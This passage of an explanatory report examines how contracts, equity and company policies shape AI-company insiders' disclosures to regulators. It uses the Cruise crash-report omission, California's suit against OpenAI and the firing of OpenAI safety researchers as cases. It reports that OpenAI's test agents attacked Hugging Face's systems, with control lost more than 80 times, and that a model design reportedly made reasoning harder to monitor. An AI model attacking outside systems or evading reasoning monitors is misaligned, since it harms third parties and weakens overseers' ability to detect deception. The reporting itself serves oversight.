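The consent requirement would do the most damage to a regulator's access to sources, because an employee who asks for permission reveals to the company that she plans to report it. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding reports to the agency.

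OpenAI disputes these allegations. Its spokesperson said the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, according to Legal Dive. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators. The lawyers' letter concerned OpenAI's "prior NDAs", so the company may already have changed some of the terms.

In a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed each disclosure. Refusals would be strong evidence that the clause had blocked information. If no one had sought permission, the result would be ambiguous, because employees might have had nothing to report or might have been afraid to ask.

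### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

A court will probably refuse to enforce a contract that bars someone from reporting wrongdoing to the government. But an employee may not know this, and may need a lawyer to find out. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how such clauses can deter people anyway.

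GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that assist whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the specialists thought that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage people from reporting if the agreements do not say which channels remain open. Specialists also said that broad agreements can do so even when they are unenforceable. Two mentioned lawyers' fees as a further deterrent.

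This is informed opinion. GAO did not measure how many reports such agreements had prevented, it selected the six organisations by judgement and referral, and it did not study AI companies separately. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a vague clause can keep the engineer quiet for as long as she believes it forbids her to report. The company could easily add a sentence to the same contract that plainly permits reports to regulators, which could remove much of the doubt.

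Three of the four government agencies that GAO examined have publicly opposed agreements that restrict reporting, but only the SEC reported acting against the agreements themselves. In the 2024 fiscal year, it brought 11 cases over attempts to impede whistleblowers, its highest annual total. The Department of Labor's workplace safety agency, OSHA, will not close a retaliation case if the settlement bars the employee from talking to the government. The Federal Trade Commission, which takes reports of fraud and scams, has warned that such terms are unenforceable, but it has no power to protect its informants from retaliation.

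### How employers keep a hold on vested shares

Employees of a listed company can sell their vested shares on the stock exchange. At a private company, they usually have to wait, possibly for years, for a tender offer, which is a sale that the company organises. The company can therefore hurt a former employee by excluding them from every sale, even if they keep all their shares. Vox pointed out that OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back vested equity. OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

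In the earlier calculation, the engineer's reporting threshold was $1.7 million if retaliation didn't affect her shares and $4.64 million if she lost all of them. By the same rough calculation, excluding her from share sales would raise the threshold to about $3.2 million if it halved the shares' value to her.

Unvested equity gives the employer simpler leverage, because an employee who resigns loses it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026 over concerns about AI safety, resigned two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon said he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. Coxon gave up equity to leave, but he did not claim that the equity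 had kept anyone from disclosing a particular danger.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and listed them on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had not listed by that day (Palazzolo, *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*).

The sums at Anthropic are far larger than in the engineer's example. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is about $44 million each, although a few very large holdings can raise an average far above what a typical employee has. Staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). Insiders still held billions of shares that they could not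 yet sell (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*).

Once these restrictions end, Anthropic will no longer decide when its staff can sell ordinary vested shares, so it will lose the kind of leverage OpenAI had over departing employees. But staff can still lose money if the share price falls. A 10 per cent fall would reduce a $44 million holding by $4.4 million, and a law against retaliation does not protect against that loss. If Friebel and Guriev's model applies, the temptation to hide bad news at Anthropic will be strongest in the months before the locked-up shares can be sold. It is too early to know whether the listing has had this effect, and the listing could also help disclosure by making employees rich enough to resign.

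The listing also brings Anthropic under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Google and Meta came under it much earlier because their parent companies were already listed. The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers also covers private companies, which is why OpenAI's employees could invoke it. Neither covers every warning about a dangerous model. An Anthropic engineer who reported that the company had misled investors about a failed safety test would have a much stronger claim to protection under securities law than one who reported only the failure.

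### Terms at other developers

The public knows much less about other developers' contracts. OpenAI's became public because people leaked them, so the lack of similar documents from a competitor does not show that its terms were milder. A clause that forbids people to mention the agreement makes the comparison even harder.

Anthropic had also used some non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in an online forum in July 2024. He said the company was removing such terms and that people who had signed them were free to say so. In a later survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, Anthropic said its agreements had no non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI safety concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs limited public disclosure but explicitly allowed reports inside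 the company and to regulators. OpenAI added that it had kept non-disparagement terms only in mutual agreements. These are the companies' own descriptions, but they suggest that regulators now have better access to insiders than journalists do.

After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published *Careless People*, a critical memoir of her time there, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book, Transformer reported. The dispute was public, and although it was not about the safety of an AI model, Meta's AI staff could reasonably take it as a sign of how the company might treat them.

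### Contractors and outside testers

Outside testers seldom hold a developer's shares, but wanting access to its next model can influence them in a similar way. Even when the contract allows frank criticism, a tester may fear that the developer will choose someone else next time. Reviewing a tester's findings before publication lets the developer catch a security leak or a factual error, but it also lets the developer delay an unwelcome finding until after the model's release, when it matters less.

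A contract can also prevent an organisation from disclosing that it works with an AI company. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, without disclosing that OpenAI had funded the work. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, later said that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians about the partnership.

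OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, so the restriction withheld information that readers needed to judge o3's high score on the test. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on this material, and the secrecy is not evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But an auditor that is contractually barred from saying who pays it cannot give readers a fair picture of its independence, even if all its published results are correct.

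A data worker's confidentiality agreement may be with an outsourcing firm, so a developer's promise not to enforce its own contracts would not protect the worker. The worker may not know which developer will use the data, or therefore whose whistleblowing channel to use. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all answered that their policies protected contractors from retaliation. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included suppliers with access to company systems, and even that wording could exclude a worker who labels data on the outsourcing firm's computers.

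### What the companies' reporting policies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer. Late in 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second. AIWI's *AI Companies* tracks six developers and lists only OpenAI as having a public policy, though its entry for Anthropic may be out of date. It rates Google DeepMind's policy as not public. The company points to Google's published code of conduct, but AIWI requires more, including details of who is protected and how investigations work. None of the six published figures on how many reports they received or what happened to the people who made them.

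In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the questions about whistleblowing. Four other developers replied as follows.

| Does the policy... | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cover safety concerns that may break no specific policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| cover misleading statements to regulators or evaluators? | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
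| allow anonymous reports with technical protection? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anonymous reports only |
| protect disclosures outside the company? | Yes | Yes | Yes | To a regulator only |

The second row matters most for audits. If the engineer discovered that her company had left the failed test out of a report to a regulator, the policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would clearly cover her concern. At OpenAI or xAI, she might have to show that the omission broke a law or fitted another category, such as pressure to suppress safety concerns, which OpenAI's policy covers.

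Some of the answers offer less protection than they first appear to. Asked about disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI chose the option for full protection, but its explanation mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws or regulations. The policy may therefore not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

OpenAI and xAI also set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Google DeepMind reported a 90-day limit for a final outcome and allowed whistleblowers to go to regulators if it missed its deadlines. A deadline matters when a model is weeks from release, because an investigation that ends after the launch may come too late to prevent harm. With a deadline, an employee also knows when she can reasonably conclude that the internal channel has failed.

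All four companies said in the survey that their whistleblowing function could investigate senior management without approval. Transformer is more sceptical about OpenAI, where it says reports go through the legal team that would also defend the company. OpenAI listed other recipients in the survey, including board members and an independent third party. Publishing the outcomes of reports would make it easier to judge which route they actually take.

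Company policies are also unclear about what counts as retaliation. xAI answered that its policy did not explicitly prohibit any of the forms of retaliation listed in the survey, such as dismissal, demotion or legal action. OpenAI objected to the question and pointed out that a general ban on retaliation already covers dismissal, demotion and cuts in pay or benefits. The survey did not ask specifically about taking away vested equity or access to share sales, the two threats that OpenAI's former employees had faced. A policy that explicitly prohibited both would be clearer to employees.

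These policies are still promises that companies wrote themselves. California now requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, but employees may not use a channel they don't trust, even if it satisfies the law. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that an AI company he did not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

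### From a motive to proof of withholding

OpenAI's exit agreements gave former employees a reason to keep quiet and gave the company a way to punish those who spoke, but they do not prove that anyone withheld information. A person who signed may have had nothing to report, or may have planned to say nothing anyway. A non-disparagement clause also suppresses opinions, and a former employee's low opinion of a company's leaders may be of little use to an auditor. Even at a developer with generous contracts and a good policy, employees may stay silent out of loyalty or because they doubt that anyone will act.

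To prove withholding, an investigator has to show that someone at the company knew a particular fact and that an auditor or regulator should have received it but did not. Contracts can then help explain why it was withheld.

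## Two cases in which regulators say they were not told

Investigators have come closest to proving all of this at Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79 per cent owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise did not build frontier models, but its cars ran on AI, and its staff knew something about a crash that regulators needed to know. California makes a similar complaint about OpenAI in a lawsuit filed in November 2026, but so far that case rests only on the state's allegations.

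### What Cruise's staff knew

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Her injuries were life-threatening, but she survived.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators about the crash, and filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024). According to the report, at 3:45 on the morning after the crash, Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matthew Wood, wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car at the time,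 and Wood replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 where the dragging of the pedestrian was discussed. At 6:28, staff received a link to a 45-second video that showed the dragging.

Senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45, but they were preoccupied with the press. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and one vice-president had written that the company was "under siege". The leaders decided not to amend Cruise's public statement or give reporters the full video. Communications staff kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior members of the team now knew this was false. They stopped saying this on 13 October, when a company lawyer objected.

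### Four briefings and three reports

Cruise offered to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, that same morning. NHTSA replied with a list of topics before the meeting. The list covered the relevant part of the crash, including how the car had moved "following impact" and whether Cruise's systems could tell that a pedestrian was trapped.

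Cruise's team expected the car's second movement to come up. In a preparatory meeting, a deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain it. Wood prepared a technical answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved again. The team chose to play the full video because it did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball", and planned to rely on it to show what had happened.

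Wood played the video from his home computer, and the connection kept failing. According to blogger Dan Luu's detailed notes on the report, someone in the NHTSA meeting remarked that the last thing one would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had done this, and participants disagree about who made the remark.

Cruise gave four main briefings to officials that day.

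| Officials briefed | What they saw | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Full video, which froze or went blank at key points | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Disputed: many Cruise staff recall playing the full video, but officials do not believe they saw it | No |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times, with no problems | Yes, after an official asked about it |

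In the last meeting, an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. The Cruise team then discussed the dragging openly. Two of the four employees there said the footage had shocked them because they hadn't known about the dragging.

NHTSA received a copy of the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. About an hour later, Cruise filed the written report that the agency requires within a day of such a crash. The report had to describe events before, during and after the crash, but it did not mention the dragging. A deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved the draft.

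The second report, due after ten days, repeated the omission. A paralegal responsible for filing it asked colleagues whether there was any news, "in particular, any status on the ped". One said no, meaning he had heard nothing about the woman's medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean nothing at all had changed and reported no updates. The employee who had set up the reporting system thought the first report should have included the dragging, but had been on holiday when Cruise filed it.

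GM urged Cruise to be more thorough in the third report, due after 30 days. Cruise's chief legal officer then told staff to make the report complete and include the dragging. Another company lawyer objected, but the report Cruise sent to NHTSA on 2 November described the dragging.

By then the dragging had been public knowledge for almost a month. Forbes had published the story on 6 October, after Aaron Peskin, a San Francisco politician, told the magazine about it. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

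### The law firm's findings and Cruise's admission

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including chat messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators. Cruise accepted the findings and published the report.

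Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, which both stood to benefit from a finding of bad judgment instead of deceit. The firm did not interview the regulators, and some laid-off Cruise employees declined to talk or did not reply. It could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Still, the firm had unlimited access to Cruise's records and published messages that badly embarrassed Cruise. Its chronology is therefore easier to trust than its conclusion about intent, which depends more on what employees told their employer's lawyers.

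Ten months later, Cruise made an admission that is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not pursue the charge as long as the company meets agreed conditions.

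The two accounts partly concern different events. Cruise's summary applies the finding of no intent to the spoken briefings of 3 October, while the criminal charge concerns the written report. A team could have tried in good faith to show the video in the morning, and someone could still have decided in the afternoon to leave the dragging out of the report. But Quinn Emanuel also examined the written reports and blamed them on lawyers who misunderstood the rules.

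Cruise sent NHTSA the full video an hour before the report, which suggests it was not trying to hide the dragging. A company lawyer later drafted a similar explanation, saying that the report was meant to notify NHTSA of the crash and that the agency already had the footage. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the rule, which plainly requires "post-crash details".

Cruise's admission carries weight because it exposed the company to a criminal penalty. But it also let Cruise avoid a trial, so no jury tested the evidence. The sources firmly establish that Cruise left out a fact it had to report. However, the sources, including the prosecutors' announcement, do not identify who meant to influence the investigation or show how many colleagues understood that intent.

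### What the omission cost Cruise

The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. It paid $500,000 in the criminal case. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, and that earlier that year it had offered $75,000 to settle claims of a cover-up that could have brought a further $1.5 million fine. The pedestrian reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* (2024).

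Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended its right to run driverless cars in California, partly because of the briefing. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Carscoops reported that it cut 24 per cent of its workforce. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, left, as did nine other people whose departures Cruise linked to its poor response. In December 2024, GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition.

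The omission did not cause all of these losses. The DMV also considered the cars a danger to the public, and GM gave commercial reasons for its decision. But someone at Cruise who looked only at the fines would have greatly underestimated how much the company could lose if a regulator stopped trusting it.

### Which incentives explain the silence

The messages contain plenty of evidence that Cruise's staff worried about its reputation. Vogt wanted to focus on the Nissan's role and avoid showing the woman's injuries. The head of government affairs agreed that officials needed to see only the first impact and the woman landing in front of the car: "Cut it there." Two of his colleagues argued for showing the fullest video available, and their view prevailed. Concern for reputation gave the team reasons both to withhold footage and to show it, since the team also feared that regulators would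 catch it hiding something.

When two senior employees discussed the DMV briefing afterward, one wrote that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". In a separate conversation, another employee said that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". These messages make it hard to believe that everyone forgot, because at least some people at Cruise noticed what the officials had missed. The company did not correct the misunderstanding that day.

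The evidence for deference to executives and lawyers is weaker. Vogt insisted on approving everything that went to the press, and a paralegal would have found it hard to add a damaging fact that senior lawyers had left out of an earlier report. But Quinn Emanuel reported no order from senior leaders to hide the dragging from regulators, and when the chief legal officer gave a clear instruction, it was to disclose. Vogt later wrote that he was "very much struggling" with the team's failure to mention the dragging, although by then he had reason to distance himself from the decision.

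Many employees may also have assumed that someone else had told the regulators. Quinn Emanuel found that there was "no captain of the ship," with different people attending different briefings and senior leaders never meeting to compare what each regulator had learned. More than 100 people had heard about the dragging, but only those in the briefings could know at first hand that nobody had mentioned it. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will speak, except that most of those outside the briefings had no particular reason to think a report was still needed.

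The people in the briefings had no such excuse. They assumed that the officials would ask, and stayed silent when the video failed.

Quinn Emanuel did not list equity, confidentiality agreements or fear of retaliation among the causes. This is only weak evidence that they played no part, because the firm's task was to establish what Cruise had disclosed, and an employee who feared the company might not have said so to its lawyers. But the Cruise case does not directly support the idea that pay or contracts kept anyone silent.

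### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, as announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on 16 November.

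In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. He says it responded to his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says those messages described only selected incidents, and only in general terms.

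OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most. OpenAI itself gave Bonta's office the higher figure, so the gap alone is not evidence that the company withheld information from the regulator. Bonta objects that he has the number but not the facts he needs to tell whether an incident was a brief lapse that staff caught at once or another attack on an outside company.

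OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to share information. METR has separately investigated the incident with OpenAI's support. Pusateri's statement, as Boone quotes it, does not address what OpenAI left out of its answers to the subpoenas.

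OpenAI may have good reasons, such as security and privacy, for withholding some material. Companies also commonly negotiate over the scope of a subpoena, and seven weeks is a short time to collect and review records of 80 incidents. But if OpenAI refused to describe the incidents confidentially to a public authority, none of this would justify the refusal.

No judge has yet ruled on the complaint's claims. Bonta is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. The court could decide the case on OpenAI's safety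 practices without settling whether the company answered the subpoenas properly. But the lawsuit gives the state another way to obtain documents, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over.

### Silence in a briefing and refusal of a demand

At Cruise, a handful of employees left a fact out of meetings that the company had offered to hold, and any of them could have corrected the omission with one sentence. California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide information in its answers to a formal demand. Companies usually leave such answers to their lawyers, so an engineer who knew about the incidents might have no say in them. Sending the state her own files would mean acting against her employer's legal position, which takes far more courage than adding a sentence to a briefing.

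The DMV did not know what it was missing until another agency told it, whereas Bonta knows that records of more than 80 incidents should exist. He can therefore describe the records he wants and ask a judge to order them produced.

Some of what OpenAI failed to report may also have been unknown to its staff. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta argues that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs. Whistleblower protection could have produced an earlier warning only if someone saw those signs and kept quiet. The complaint's opening account does not say which employees knew what, whereas the Cruise report often does, to the minute.

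### Cases that nobody discovers

Both companies came under scrutiny after they harmed someone outside the company. Cruise's car injured a pedestrian on a public street, with cameras running, and officials from several agencies compared what they had seen. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that noticed and complained. A failed safety test on an internal model has no victim or outside witness, so a company that left it out of a report would be much less likely to face an inquiry. Regulators can therefore learn more from known cases about withholding after accidents than about withholding before them.

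They also cannot show how common withholding is. Two cases were discovered, but there might have been four in all, or 200. Investigators do not write long reports about companies that told regulators everything, so there is nothing to compare Cruise with. Many firms may have the same anxious executives and unclear lines of responsibility and still report their accidents in full.

To estimate how often companies withhold information, a regulator would have to pick company reports at random, including those nobody complained about, and check each against the original test logs and internal messages. Even this would miss anything staff never wrote down.

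## What happened to insiders who spoke

Insiders can judge the danger of speaking partly by what happened to others who did. OpenAI staff have a recent example from 1 October 2026, when the company fired three of its safety researchers.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had taken part in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

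OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on handling information. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). After the three objected in public, OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

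OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a slightly different statement from the company, that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That leaves open whether the work was part of the problem.

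The researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to three OpenAI bodies that oversee safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they ever went beyond their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. In the letter and in posts online, each also gave a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
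|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
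| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Balesni's precautions concerned his effort to get several companies to commit to keeping their AI models' reasoning readable, a separate project from the METR investigation. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of deception. Balesni says he discussed the project with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it.

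The same subject seems to have led to the inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a design used in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 22 October. In September, security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

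OpenAI reportedly suspected the three safety researchers it fired of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), drawing on the same report, adds that OpenAI considered the messaging app Signal an unapproved channel but said that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

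Korbak and colleagues deny that they were The Information's source and say the article damaged their own efforts to limit designs of this kind. This leaves open whether any of them told Greenblatt something confidential, although Balesni has separately said that he never shared company secrets. Their letter appeared two weeks before the report about Signal and does not mention the app.

### Why outsiders cannot yet settle the dispute

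By late October OpenAI had not publicly described what the three did or which information they mishandled. Korbak says the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The messages to Greenblatt are not public, and some may no longer exist. METR may be able to say whether Korbak told it anything improper, but it declined to comment to NPR. Because METR depends on OpenAI for access, its silence is weak evidence for either side.

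Both sides have reasons to describe events selectively. The researchers have careers to protect. OpenAI is accused of punishing candour, but it may be unable to defend itself without revealing secrets. It had another reason to worry about spying. Free Press Journal reported that authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

Both accounts could also be partly true. A researcher might break a real rule that managers had long ignored, and the company might enforce it only because the researcher had become a nuisance. To find out, an investigator would need the policies in force in September and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal or talked to outside researchers. If it had fired people with no history of safety advocacy for the same conduct, its account would be much more convincing.

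None of the three says they were reporting wrongdoing to a regulator, so this may not be a whistleblowing case. The case matters for audits because an outside evaluator needs people inside the company to explain what it is looking at. If Korbak's account is right, an employee can lose their job over how they talk to an auditor the company invited. If OpenAI's account is right, staff can talk to auditors safely within the rules, but they still need to know what the rules are. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out the rules so that "no one has to guess".

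OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations, which also include keeping METR's access and preserving the ability to monitor models. In a memo OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader told staff that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". EconoTimes reported that by 23 October the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors but had given no date. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings to cut back on audits. That fear will have proved wrong if the assessors get the wide access that Sam Altman promised in September.

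Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives responded to the firings with a letter asking Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on models in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The letter does not oblige the company to publish its evidence.

### Earlier departures from AI companies

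OpenAI has fired researchers for alleged leaking, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was fired in April 2024. He disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the detailed account of the firing came from Aschenbrenner himself. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI seem to agree that he shared something with outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was confidential, which nobody can judge without seeing the document.

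Early in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The timing makes retaliation possible but does not prove it. As far as the public knows, her case involved an objection to a product decision and no hidden information, so it is better evidence about the risk of disagreeing with management than about the risk of informing a regulator.

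In all of these cases, OpenAI cited misconduct, the employees denied it, and the evidence stayed private. A company trying to get rid of critics would probably act this way, because employers rarely admit to retaliation, but an honest company could produce the same record. Researchers who worry most about safety also tend to talk most to outside experts, so even a fair rule against sharing information would catch them more often than their colleagues.

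Other insiders left by choice. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI resigned or announced their departures in one week of February 2026, some with public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page letter that said "the world is in peril". A warning this general may sway public opinion, but it gives a regulator nothing specific to investigate.

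Tom Cunningham, a data scientist, reportedly left OpenAI because it had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees quit over the issue and that Cunningham now works at METR. His move suggests that an insider who falls out with a developer can still find work in AI safety, though probably for much less money. In the engineer's calculation, organisations like METR reduce L, the cost of losing her job.

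### From internal reports to anonymous disclosure

AIWI has published a collection of cases to help insiders decide whether to speak. It reviewed more than 70 cases and chose 22, six of which involve people who gave their names. One covers Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signatories. The other five cover Frances Haugen of Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, and Shane Jones, who raised concerns about Microsoft's image generator.

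All six tried internal channels before going outside their companies. Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Jones took his concerns about violent and sexualised images to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. AIWI found some change at the company in all six cases.

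Outcomes for the whistleblowers varied widely. Three of them founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company where they raised concerns. But according to AIWI, Tesla put Krupski under surveillance and penalised him after he reported safety problems there. He won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but he is still out of work. For someone with an AI engineer's salary and equity, a similar award would cover almost none of the loss.

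The other 16 cases come from insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists, and AIWI's published examples date from March 2025 to February 2026. Several include details an auditor would want. In April 2025, people at OpenAI said the company had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. More than 30 current and former data workers at xAI said its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. xAI had made no reports in 2024 to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of such material.

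AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces disclosure by named people. The numbers suggest, but do not prove, that insiders have changed their behaviour. The six named cases span most of a decade, while AIWI says it looked for anonymous ones only over the past year. Journalists quoted unnamed employees of technology companies long before then. Some of the 16 cases also have little to do with safety, such as a report that a $500 billion data-centre project had signed no deals after six months.

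The collection has other limits. AIWI supports whistleblowers and did not ask the companies for their side, so its accounts of disputed departures, such as Gebru's, mostly follow the insider's version. The collection is also generous in judging insiders' impact. For example, it credits Kokotajlo with influencing California's SB 53 but says that nobody knows how direct the link was.

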